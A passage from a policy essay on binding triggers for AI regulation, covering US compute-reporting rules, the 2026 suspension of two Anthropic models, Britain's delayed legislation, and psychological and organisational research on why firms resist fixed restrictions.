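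Nie and Schultz think triggers make an agency more certain to act and therefore more accountable. Agencies avoid them largely because they want to keep their discretion. In the owl example, the agency would need money every year to count owls, and it would have to defend the choice of 40 pairs, a number biologists may disagree about. If the count fell to 39, an environmental group could sue if logging continued, and a timber company could sue if logging stopped.

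A California case from 2007 illustrates the compromise that agencies prefer. Federal wildlife officials had approved the operation of the state's two major water projects, which pump water from the habitat of the delta smelt, a small threatened fish. Their plan set trigger levels for the smelt, but crossing one only prompted a group of biologists to meet and recommend a response, which the water managers could decline. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne*, a federal judge rejected the plan, partly because it did not require anyone to protect the fish.

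Nie and Schultz's work is qualitative, so it can't show how much each of an agency's motives matters. Unlike AI regulators, wildlife agencies often manage the land themselves, so a trigger may stop their own projects, whereas an AI trigger would mostly stop other organizations' projects.

### The American reporting rule

The compute trigger in Executive Order 14110 required much less of officials than the banking law did. Companies above its threshold of 10^26 operations had to report to the Department of Commerce, but the department did not have to act on the reports. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. The department began collecting information in early 2024.

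In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring the reports every quarter. Companies would disclose any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The proposal also covered owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

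The bureau asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should store their confidential information, and whether the thresholds were right. Opponents of Executive Order 14110 also questioned whether a law about defence production could support permanent oversight of commercial software. The Republican Party had already promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed another order revoking existing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

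General opposition to regulation, and the worry that it would make the United States lose its technological lead, explain this history better than an agency's fear of being bound. Commerce itself had proposed the reporting rule, which would have given it information without forcing it to act.

### A secret threshold for voluntary tests

Those motives also weakened the next federal measure. On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of a new AI order, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a different version on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR describes that version as scaled back and relays reports that he rejected the first draft after David Sacks raised concerns (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

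The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains a threshold. It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also decline, and the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before release.

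The administration therefore accepted a capability measurement and a threshold but attached no duty to them. Secrecy also removes most of the blame for inaction, because outsiders can't see that a model has crossed the threshold. Governments also have legitimate reasons to keep a test secret, since developers could tune a model to a published test and the questions might help attackers.

The order also divides the work among many agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead, and they consult others, including Commerce, which has the government's specialist AI testers. With a binding trigger, the government would have to decide whose measurement counts. In September, senators drafting a bill that would include a power to block releases were still arguing about who would run the tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington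 block unsafe models*.

A White House official confirmed in August that the framework for these voluntary tests was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Later federal measures have also been voluntary. The companies' White House Accord is a pledge. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which NIST, the Commerce agency that houses the AI testers, issued with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency.

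Officials have some reason to worry about foreign competitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, came close to the best American models in some fields at a fraction of the price. If a trigger halted an American model for three months, a rival could use the time to catch up. This is a reasonable argument against action triggers, but requiring quarterly reports from 15 companies would hardly have slowed those companies down.

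### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a publicly released version with safeguards. According to S&P Global (2026), Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at that scale.

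Commerce used its power over exports to send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal sources in the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

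The essay finds both a poor fit. The regulation concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be an export if it "releases" the technology. Fable users see only the model's answers, not its code or parameters, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that the answers alone let foreign laboratories copy a model through distillation.

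Members of Congress questioned the procedure. Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the statute requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter Commerce had issued did not need one.

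Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the stated reason was the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics, and that it understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down.

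The restrictions ended in two steps after daily talks. On June 26 Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In its letter, the department noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and access returned on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

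The episode shows why officials value discretion. They acted without waiting for a model to fail an agreed test, and they obtained a promise about future releases that an automatic suspension would not have produced. Their discretionary power may also have influenced other companies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

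A preset trigger might also have worked badly. Anthropic had not claimed that Fable was impossible to jailbreak, and it believed that every safeguard in the industry had narrow weaknesses of this sort. It thought a rule that suspended a model whenever someone found such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases. If the rule instead required a universal jailbreak, which defeats safeguards across a wide range of tasks, it would not have applied to Fable.

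But without a published standard, no one could tell whether the government was treating Anthropic fairly. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June directive as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no such restriction, although Anthropic said it could do the same things. A public test applied to every developer would have shown whether the suspicion of punishment was justified.

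Executives at frontier companies came to see this improvised oversight as more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to a Politico report summarised in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). The Straits Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to such complaints by proposing an independent regulator in which companies would have a significant say, like the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

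Discretion can also produce long periods of inaction. S&P Global notes that, as of July, the same bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A lawmaker asked Kessler why the bureau had not acted on an October 2025 request from four committee chairmen to deal with several high-risk industries. Kessler told the hearing he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

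### Britain's delay

The British government has promised binding rules and repeatedly put them off. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation. The government had still not introduced a bill by September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. In its formal reply to the committee on November 20, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

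Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that he wants common international principles before national legislation, and the government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the November summit. Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before then. The four principles in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* include human control and independent checks on developers, but they set no threshold at which anyone would have to act.

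Britain's reluctance to bind itself probably stems more from its dependence on foreign companies than from a shortage of expertise, which may matter more elsewhere. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and the latest Budget added £500 million for a group of programmes that includes this testing. But Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, as Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Even the institute's testing depends on access that others can withdraw. The Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from seeing frontier models, and the institute had only recently resumed its work in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

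A British trigger that delayed a release might lead a company to launch elsewhere first. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused its delays. The four-point difference is a better guide to the effect of the EU's AI rules than the full 11 percent, though other European laws, such as those on privacy, may account for part of it.

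In October, according to Smith, the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith criticises the lack of scrutiny. A developer could come under the bill if an energy company or data centre relied on its model.

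Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, had a different complaint about the plans that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that month. She saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The proposed clause would provide the power but leave ministers to decide when, and against whom, to use it.

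## What psychology says about restricted options

Ministers who want to decide case by case and companies that fight a fixed limit are both protecting a freedom to choose later. They may have good practical reasons, but psychologists have found that people can also value a freedom more because someone threatens to take it away, and less once it has clearly gone. Both findings could help explain why AI triggers attract so much opposition while legislators are still debating them. However, the experiments tested students and members of the public, not companies, on matters such as speed limits and computer games.

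### Reactance and rationalisation

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm set out his theory of reactance, the motivation to defend or regain a threatened freedom. Reactance occurs only if people believe they have the freedom. When a ban or even strong pressure threatens that freedom, they may argue or disobey to restore it, and they come to want the restricted option more. Kivetz (2005), in *Promotion Reactance*, gives the example of someone who feels free to do x, y or z. A threat to x makes x more attractive to that person.

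In an early experiment by Brehm and colleagues, participants rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. How strongly people react to a restriction depends on how important the freedom seems and how far the threat to it extends, according to *We're all in this together*, a study of responses to pandemic rules. Kivetz notes that people also react more strongly when a restriction implies further restrictions later.

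AI developers have long released models without asking permission, so they have a freedom to lose. Drug companies have needed approval to sell new medicines for decades, so an approval requirement gives them less reason to feel a loss. If a legislator proposed a trigger that could delay releases, an AI executive might start to value quick releases more. Reactance requires this change in value, so an executive who opposes the bill only because delays have always been expensive is not showing reactance.

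Schumpe and Leander (2025) write in *Rebels for a Reason* that reactance as a motivation is still largely a theoretical assumption, because attempts to measure that motivation have mostly picked up anger and counterarguments.

Other psychologists found the opposite response, rationalisation, in which people come to see an unavoidable restriction as better or the lost freedom as less important. *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) argued that people find an event more desirable when they think it is more likely to happen. For decades, one line of research predicted that smokers would resent a smoking ban, while the other predicted that they would learn to like it.

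### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction that is sure to take effect but react against the same restriction if it might still fail.

In their first study, 76 undergraduates read online that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

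Students who thought the law was certain had more favourable attitudes than the control group (p = .04). Those who thought it could still fail had less favourable attitudes, but this result narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). If the uncertain law had no effect on attitudes, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time.

The pattern was clearer among students who often drove in the city. In the researchers' statistical model, frequent drivers liked the law more than the control group did when it was certain and less when it was uncertain (both p = .02), while infrequent drivers showed neither effect. This fits the theory, since people who rarely drive lose little from a lower limit.

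The study was small. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 students, and both main differences were a little over half a standard deviation. A study with groups of 25 would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about 40 percent of the time.

The second study was larger, with 258 American adults, and concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. It also addressed another explanation of the first result, which was that students who read that officials might vote against a law could have concluded that the law was a bad idea, without feeling any threat to their freedom. The researchers therefore told half the participants that the ban was planned in the United States and the other half that it was planned in India. Possible opposition in the legislature would suggest a bad law in either country, but only the American ban would restrict the participants.

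Within each half, some participants read about a ban that was certain to pass, some about one with a quite small chance of defeat, and some about one with a reasonable chance of defeat. The control group read only about the dangers of phone use. Participants then rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much it would bother them if they couldn't.

Participants who read that a phone ban was certain to take effect in America placed less importance on using a phone than those who read the same about India. When the ban might still be defeated, those facing the American ban placed more importance on using a phone than those reading about the Indian one, and their reaction was about as strong when the chance of defeat was small as when it was larger. In the control group, the country made no difference.

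The overall pattern was strong (p < .001), but some comparisons between pairs of groups are harder to judge. A standard two-group test has one degree of freedom in its numerator, but Laurin and colleagues list three, which changes the p-value for a given test statistic. They report p = .04 for the comparison between the ban with a small chance of defeat and the American control group, while a standard two-group test with the same statistic would give about .10. A strict correction for multiple comparisons could explain the three degrees of freedom, in which case the evidence would be stronger than it appears.

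Direct replications of these two studies are hard to find. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), suggests that attention matters as well as certainty. People responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they noticed it but had little mental capacity to spare. A company's lobbyists are paid to notice restrictions and have time to think about them, so they are unlikely to accept a rule for either reason.

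Some of the older research behind rationalisation is also in doubt. It draws on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people adjust their attitudes to reduce conflict with what they have done. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) failed to replicate a classic dissonance experiment, and *When replication fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses what researchers can conclude from that failure. The failed replication does not refute the speed-limit study, which used a different method, but it is a reason for new tests.

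### Before and after a rule takes effect

The largest body of evidence compares planned rules with rules already in force. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) found that people showed more reactance to policies before they took effect than afterwards. It draws on existing survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with another 4,629. The researchers preregistered all six experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not quietly change the analysis to suit the results.

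The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in several European countries, American seatbelt laws and stricter Dutch speed limits, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). In the experiments, the researchers asked people in Britain and Germany about policies such as a vaccine mandate and new taxes on alcohol and meat. They told half of them that the measures were about to take effect and half that the measures had been in place for a year.

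Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference to what people pay attention to. Before a policy takes effect, people think mostly about what they will personally lose, such as a habit or a convenience. Once it is in force, they think more about its benefits to society. The experiments support this explanation, since people who read about a policy's social benefits beforehand reacted less strongly against it.

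The experiments are better evidence than the surveys that timing itself matters, because opinion in a country can change over several years for many reasons. But someone who hears that a rule has been in place for a year may also assume it caused no disaster. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* notes that the study did not account for trust in government.

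These results suggest that certainty alone doesn't determine how people respond to a restriction. People reacted more strongly against a measure about to take effect than against one already in force, even though the upcoming measure was nearly certain. The two sets of studies don't contradict each other, because Laurin's team compared having no law with having one that was certain to take effect, while Granulo's team compared a future rule with an existing one. Attitudes could improve when a rule becomes certain and improve again when it takes effect.

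In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) found this second improvement in three field studies. San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect were more favourable to it than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. After a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios began in Ontario, smokers reported having smoked in those places less than they had said before the ban. In the third study, which was preregistered, Americans became more favourable to Donald Trump's first presidency within three days of his inauguration. Even people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony showed this shift, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

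These changes came before people could have learned much about how the bans or the presidency would work out. But the size of the shift varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes changed less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

Reactance to a rule can also do harm beyond that rule. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) studied mandatory COVID-19 vaccination using surveys and two preregistered experiments in Germany and the United States. Reactance to the mandates could make people less willing to get a flu vaccination or follow other protective measures. A rule that people would eventually accept may still do harm before they accept it.

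### Paying to keep options open

Most of these studies asked people for their opinions, but Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, measured what people would give up to keep an option available. Participants had 100 clicks to use in a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room earned a few cents, and a click on another door moved the player there but earned nothing. For some players, all three doors stayed available. For the others, an unused door shrank with every click and disappeared for good after 15 clicks unless the player clicked on it, which restored it to full size.

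In the first experiment, with 157 people, players switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors were safe and 16.7 times when they could vanish. All three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average, so a player lost about 3 cents with every switch. Players with vanishing doors earned 14 percent less than they would have by staying in one room, and players with safe doors earned 8 percent less. The game paid at most about $3, so the 14 percent loss was roughly 42 cents.

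Some switching made sense, because players did not know that the rooms paid the same. In the second experiment, the researchers told some players that the averages were equal and let others practise first, but both groups still switched more when doors could disappear. In the third experiment, an extra fee of 3 cents per switch did not remove the effect either.

The fourth experiment tested whether players wanted flexibility or disliked losing a door. Some could bring back a vanished door at no extra charge, so its disappearance left them no worse off. They still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely concluded that aversion to loss explained more of the behaviour than a desire for flexibility.

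Other researchers have repeated the main finding but disagree about whether the behaviour is irrational. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) ran a similar game with 63 students. The threat of losing options had a large effect, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in switching that other measured factors did not explain. But the students also switched most when they expected payoffs to decline with use, which is a good reason to keep alternatives. The table compares games in which players had 100 clicks.

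| Experiment | Average switches, safe options | Average switches, vanishing options |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and Ariely, equal average payoffs | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Shin and Ariely, after practice, with an extra fee for some players | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| Shin and Ariely, unequal payoffs | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Neth and colleagues, payoffs expected to stay stable | 5.5 | 8.9 |

In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) had 32 people play a game with nine doors. Players whose doors could vanish kept about four to six when all the doors paid equally well, but only one to three when some paid clearly better than others. People therefore seem to hold on to too many options mainly when they can't tell which are worth having.

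*Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) reports two larger experiments with 700 people and six options. When payoffs were stable and options could not vanish, by the end players chose one of the two best options 96 percent of the time in the first experiment and 93 percent in the second. When options could vanish, both figures fell to 82 percent. The researchers still counted vanished options among the best two, so part of the fall may have occurred because some players had already let a good option disappear.

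A company might behave like these players if it fought to keep the right to release a model that failed its own safety tests, even though it never planned to use that right. The free-restoration result suggests that the promise of a quick appeal might reassure such a company less than lawmakers expect. But the value of AI options can change rapidly, so it is often sensible to keep one that looks worthless today.

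### Triggers that are pending, amendable or open to repeal

Laurin and colleagues define uncertain restrictions broadly, including any rule that still needs approval, is difficult to enforce, exempts some people or might be repealed. By this definition, most AI triggers are uncertain. The FRONTIER Act has not passed Congress. New York weakened and delayed the RAISE Act after its governor signed it, and a federal law could still override it along with the California and Illinois acts. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. This recent history gives executives reason to expect that the next trigger will be defeated or weakened.

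If people at AI companies react as the participants did, they should oppose a trigger most strongly while its future is uncertain and less once it seems permanent. Repeated revision could prolong the opposition. This is a particular problem for compute thresholds, because efficiency gains make a fixed number obsolete and every amendment gives opponents another chance to remove the rule. Lawmakers could try to make the duty itself permanent and leave only the number open to adjustment. No experiment described here tested whether people respond differently to uncertainty about the number than to uncertainty about the duty.

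The experiments also did not test uncertainty about whether an established rule will apply. Participants who read that a ban was certain to take effect knew that it would restrict them. An AI company may be sure that an evaluation trigger will become law without knowing whether its next model will cross the limit. That uncertainty might sustain reactance, or the company might treat it as an ordinary business risk.

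People can rationalise a bad rule as well as a good one, so acceptance after a rule takes effect does not show that the rule is good. If companies stopped complaining about a trigger, lawmakers would still need to check whether it covered the right models and reduced the danger. Laurin and colleagues doubted that people would rationalise every restriction that was certain to take effect, since some are too sudden or too repugnant. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 was sudden, and it was not absolute, because the company and the government were holding daily talks about ending it.

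### From individuals to companies

Founders and chief executives can resent a restriction, and some have enough control to turn that resentment into company policy. In most large companies, though, lawyers, finance staff and perhaps a board also review lobbying decisions. They might correct an executive's exaggerated sense of threat, or they might share it. The experiments can't show which, because participants answered alone and had little or nothing at stake.

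A company that calculated coldly would also lobby hardest before a vote. Suppose that a trigger would cost the company an amount K, and that a campaign costing c would lower the chance of the trigger becoming law by d. The campaign is worthwhile if

dK > c.

Suppose a law would cost a company $50 million. A $2 million campaign that lowers the chance of passage by 10 percentage points has an expected saving of $5 million, so the company should pay for it. Once the law has passed and nobody can repeal it, lobbying is a waste of money, though it can become worthwhile again if repeal becomes possible. The company would also have less reason to complain once it had hired its compliance staff and paid for its testing software. Opposition would therefore rise and fall much as it does in the experiments, even without reactance.

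Laurin's explanation of reactance is close to this calculation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, she reasons that fighting a restriction is pointless if it can't be beaten, but that if it can, wanting the forbidden thing more can motivate a person to fight. Reactance might be a rough, emotional way of following a sensible strategy.

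The two explanations differ over what changes a company's estimate of K, the cost of losing the freedom. A calculating company changes its estimate only when it learns something new about the trigger or its own business. Under reactance, the threat itself makes the freedom seem more valuable. If executives came to feel that losing it would cost $100 million instead of $50 million, they would be willing to spend up to $10 million on the same campaign instead of $5 million.

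Public statements can't settle the matter, because a company has reason to exaggerate costs while a bill is pending and to be polite to its regulator afterwards. Private estimates would be more useful. If a company's internal estimate of the cost of a month's delay was $50 million before a bill appeared, $100 million while it was pending and $40 million after it passed, with no change in the product, the competition or the rule's terms, that would be good evidence of reactance followed by rationalisation. If the private estimate stayed at $50 million while the public one doubled, the company was probably bargaining.

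Researchers could also adapt the 2012 experiments for executives. They could tell a random half that a trigger was certain to become law and the other half that it might fail, then ask them all confidentially what a month's delay would cost. The chance of the law passing doesn't affect that cost, so a consistent difference between the halves would suggest a psychological effect. Executives at exempt companies could serve as a comparison, as the participants who read about India did. The answers would have to be truly confidential, or respondents might inflate them to influence policy.

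A version of the free-restoration test would also help. If a company fought just as hard against a suspension it could end at once, with almost no effort or expense, as against one lasting three months, ordinary calculation would not easily explain it. If a company responded to a trigger by dropping an unrelated safety test that it found useful, it would resemble the people who became less willing to have a flu vaccination. That evidence would be weaker, because the company might be withdrawing cooperation to gain leverage over the government.

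## How organisations respond to losing discretion

A company can resist a preset rule even if nobody there resents the restriction. Being able to decide later, with more information, is worth money, and economists call this option value. A binding trigger removes it, because lawmakers settle what will happen before anyone has examined the particular case.

### What discretion is worth to a company

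Suppose a new model fails a safety test. There is a 70 percent chance that the result is a false alarm and a 30 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model earns the firm $100 million. Releasing a dangerous one costs the firm $200 million and other people $1 billion. If the law requires a delay after every failed test, nobody gains or loses anything.

A firm with discretion can investigate before deciding. Suppose its investigation clears every false alarm but misses half of the real dangers. The firm then releases a safe model 70 percent of the time and a dangerous one 15 percent of the time, and holds back a dangerous one in the remaining 15 percent. The average results are:

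firm = 0.70 × 100 + 0.15 × (−200) = 70 − 30 = 40

other people = 0.15 × (−1,000) = −150

society as a whole = 40 − 150 = −110

The firm would pay up to 40 to keep its discretion, although society would be 110 better off with the delay. Leaving other people's losses out of the calculation is enough to create this conflict, even if everyone at the firm judges the danger correctly.

How much the two sides disagree depends on how good the investigation is. If it misses a share m of the real dangers, the firm gets 70 − 60m and society gets 70 − 360m.

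| What happens after a failed test | Firm | Other people | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without investigating | 10 | −300 | −290 |
| Investigation that misses half the dangers | 40 | −150 | −110 |
| Investigation that misses a tenth of the dangers | 64 | −30 | 34 |

The firm prefers discretion to the delay no matter how poor its investigation is. Society does better with discretion only if the investigation misses fewer than about 19 percent of real dangers. A company that could prove its investigations were that good would have a strong argument against an automatic delay, but the error rates for these tests are unknown.

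Legal liability would also bring the two sides closer. If the firm expected to pay more than about 27 percent of other people's losses, it would lose money by releasing a model after the weaker investigation. It would then choose to delay, and a law requiring the delay would cost it nothing.

Competition over release dates makes discretion less safe. Suppose the investigation takes a month, and a rival's launch in that month halves what a safe model earns. Investigating would then bring the firm 0.70 × 50 − 30 = 5, while releasing at once would still bring 10. The firm skips the investigation, and society's expected loss grows to 290. If the law made every firm spend the same month investigating, none would fall behind by doing so, and the firm would again earn about 40. A firm could therefore sensibly support a compulsory investigation while opposing a compulsory delay.

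### Oliver's five responses

Companies can do more than support or oppose a rule. In "Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes" (1991), the organisation theorist Christine Oliver described five ways organisations respond to outside pressure. In order of increasing resistance, they can acquiesce, compromise, avoid, defy or manipulate.

An organisation can comply with an order without agreeing with it. Kahn reported that Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same night. According to Greenberg Traurig, though, the company described the security problem behind the order as narrow.

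Organisations compromise when they meet part of a demand or bargain over it, as in the White House accord that six technology executives signed in September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from hacking systems in unintended ways. They accepted some outside checking, but the agreement is voluntary.

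Avoidance includes hiding nonconformity. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 American start-ups. Investors and clients wanted to hear about AI, so the entrepreneurs used the term in their marketing, though many thought it had no precise technical meaning. "It's just a buzz word," one said. Many also valued scientific rigour and tried to maintain it in their work. The pressure came from investors and clients, so the study is only a loose guide to how a large laboratory would treat a regulator.

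Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged state AI laws in court. At the end of 2025 it sued California over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI argues that the law takes trade secrets without compensation and unconstitutionally compels speech, according to National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026). In April 2026 it also sued Colorado over the state's 2024 AI act. Its complaint quoted the governor's own reservations about the act, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). Colorado has since replaced the act with a lighter disclosure rule. The law firm Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure and legal challenges. xAI's lawsuit was not the only cause, because a working group convened by the governor had proposed revisions the month before xAI sued.

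Manipulation, in Oliver's sense, means trying to influence or control the source of the pressure, and it need not involve deceit. Reuters reports that Leading the Future, a political group, is spending millions of dollars on at least 48 congressional races. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it a combined $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. OpenAI says this was a personal donation, so the investment firm's money is the clearer example of an organisation's response.

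Oliver also predicted when organisations would resist. The table follows the summary in a blog post, *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022).

| Factor | Resistance is more likely when |
|---|---|
| Cause | Complying would do little for the organisation's reputation or efficiency |
| Constituents | Different groups make conflicting demands, or the organisation depends little on them |
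| Content | The rule conflicts with the organisation's goals or limits its discretion |
| Control | Legal penalties are weak, or few others have adopted the practice voluntarily |
| Context | The future is fairly predictable, or organisations have few ties with one another |

The prediction about discretion matches the worked case, in which the firm loses 40 under a binding delay. Winecoff and Watkins found a similar contrast among the entrepreneurs they studied, who welcomed privacy rules but had more mixed views of the Food and Drug Administration's process for approving AI medical devices. An approval process can delay a product, but the entrepreneurs also saw privacy rules as closer to their own values, so the study can't isolate the effect of losing discretion.

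Oliver predicts that legal penalties make companies more compliant. Winecoff and Watkins attribute the opposite prediction to her, apparently by mistake. Anthropic's quick compliance in June fits Oliver's prediction, because the government had an immediate legal power over its products. xAI's lawsuits fit less well, because xAI challenged laws that states could enforce against it.

The theory has so many factors that it can explain almost any response after the event. It is more useful when researchers measure the factors across many organisations, as Goodstein (1994) did in *Institutional Pressures and Strategic Responsiveness* for employers under pressure to help staff with family responsibilities. Frontier AI has too few companies for a similar statistical study.

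### Policies that leave daily work unchanged

A company can also accept a rule on paper and carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures because outsiders consider them proper, whether or not they improve the work. When a procedure gets in the way, the organisation can protect its reputation by keeping the procedure formally while working as before. Managers describe goals vaguely, leave staff to settle practical problems informally, and limit inspection, which might expose the gap between procedure and practice. For example, Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

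They did not think this was necessarily fraudulent. Staff who believe in the organisation may work hard to make things turn out well, and flexible practice can suit a particular case better than the written rule. Outsiders often cooperate too. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees may take credentials at face value because trust is easier than inspection.

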